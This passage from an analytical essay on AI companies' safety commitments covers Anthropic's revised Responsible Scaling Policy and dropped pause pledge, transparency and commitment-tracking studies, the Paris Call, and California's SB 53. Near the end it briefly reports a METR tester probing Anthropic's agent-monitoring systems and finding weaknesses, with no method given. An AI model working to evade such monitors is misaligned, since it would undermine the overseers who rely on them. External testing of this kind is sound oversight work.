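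This is the best evidence that a framework changed what a lab built, because Anthropic had described the safeguard before needing it. But this is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its requirements for preventing theft about a week before activating the protections. The security standard no longer had to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model.

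On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections remain in the first group. Security strong enough to resist theft by most governments, which the old policy required for more dangerous models, is now in the second. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

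Many people felt misled. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises from any lab worthless.

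Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that a footnote had long let the company lower its safeguards in some circumstances. From the second version of the policy, in October 2024, these included cases where a competitor had reached the same danger level without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. Williams and Freund never expected Anthropic to pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other labs will drop their promises without offering anything in return.

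Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if these pose significant extra risk, and outside experts must review a report in certain circumstances. Outsiders get more information than before, but Anthropic still sets the goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from the published reports. It also changes the rules often. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) was the fourth update in less than five months.

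A technical problem would have weakened the old promise even if Anthropic had kept it. An if-then commitment works only if people can tell when the "if" has happened. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, labs have already released more powerful models. Anthropic chose to apply its safeguards in these uncertain cases. A less careful company could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing, and Williams and Freund note that a lab has a strong incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if that means stopping work.

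### Grading the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main model. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects from the sources of the training data to how often the company enforces its rules for users. Seven companies submitted reports for scoring, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six.

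| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly everything the researchers ask for and stay in business. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large labs want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their rules for users.

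Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, including the two that came last. Better evidence of a decline in transparency is when a company stops publishing facts it used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

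The index measures disclosure, not whether companies keep their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring the latter in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Starting in 2023, 16 companies each made up to eight safety commitments to the American government. The researchers divided these into specific actions and checked public information for evidence of each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a company that protects its models well without disclosing how would also score zero, and it might have good security reasons not to disclose.

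*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the text of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from industries that already manage serious dangers. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best features of all 12 would have scored only 52%. Most companies hadn't put a number on how much risk they would accept, or stated which capabilities would make them stop development.

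All three studies rely on what companies have made public. A lab could raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does. The scores are therefore most useful for showing which promises are too vague to check.

The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

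In Seoul, companies promised a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could check who had produced one. The Paris promise lets each company decide when outside testing is appropriate, so a company that never invites a tester could still claim to have kept it. The promise to send alerts about incidents is easier to check, at least when an incident becomes public some other way.

### Empty signals or enforceable commitments

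On the sceptical reading, these documents are symbolic compliance. Companies publish whatever makes them look responsible and leave out or withdraw anything that would seriously burden them. This fits most model cards. Developers usually describe how they trained a model, which they already know, but rarely report how its failures vary across groups, which they would have to investigate. It also fits Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause, which had not yet forced it to stop.

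On the more hopeful reading, even a weak promise is useful because outsiders can build on it. Critics could see exactly what Anthropic had removed from its policy because it publishes every version. California legislators could require frameworks because labs had already shown that they could write them. SB 53 gives these once-voluntary documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about their compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

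That force is limited because, under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Since the company can be held to what it writes, its lawyers have a reason to promise less. Anthropic now covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so its most ambitious goals may be the hardest for a regulator to enforce. A fine of $1 million is also small compared with what a frontier lab could lose by delaying a model.

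The sceptical reading is more convincing for model cards than for safety frameworks. Nearly all popular models now have a card, but there is little sign that writing the card changed the model. Frameworks have probably led to some real safeguards, at least at Anthropic. But there is no good evidence yet that a framework has made a lab give up a large commercial advantage, which is when a framework would matter most.

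Better evidence would have to come from inside companies. An auditor could list every time a model came close to one of a lab's thresholds, then use dated records to compare what managers had planned with what they did. If the documents are empty signals, labs will tend to redefine the threshold or reinterpret the test whenever a safeguard would delay a release, whereas real commitments will make some releases late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes this kind of outside assessment of labs' safety and security practices.

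Some of this work has begun. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, which nobody could have discovered by reading the policy.

Anthropic's change of policy also offers a rough test. The company no longer promises to build security that could resist most governments, but it still recommends such security to the industry. If Anthropic builds it about as quickly as it would have under the old policy, the promise probably had little effect. If the work slows down or stops, the promise may have mattered, although a shortage of money or staff could also be the cause.

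Because there are so many model cards, researchers could test more rigorously whether the cards change practice. Hugging Face could ask a random half of the people uploading a model which groups of users they had tested it on, and ask the other half nothing new. The researchers should count how many people in each half run a new test or upload a corrected model in the following month, not how many fill in the box, since anyone can type "not applicable".
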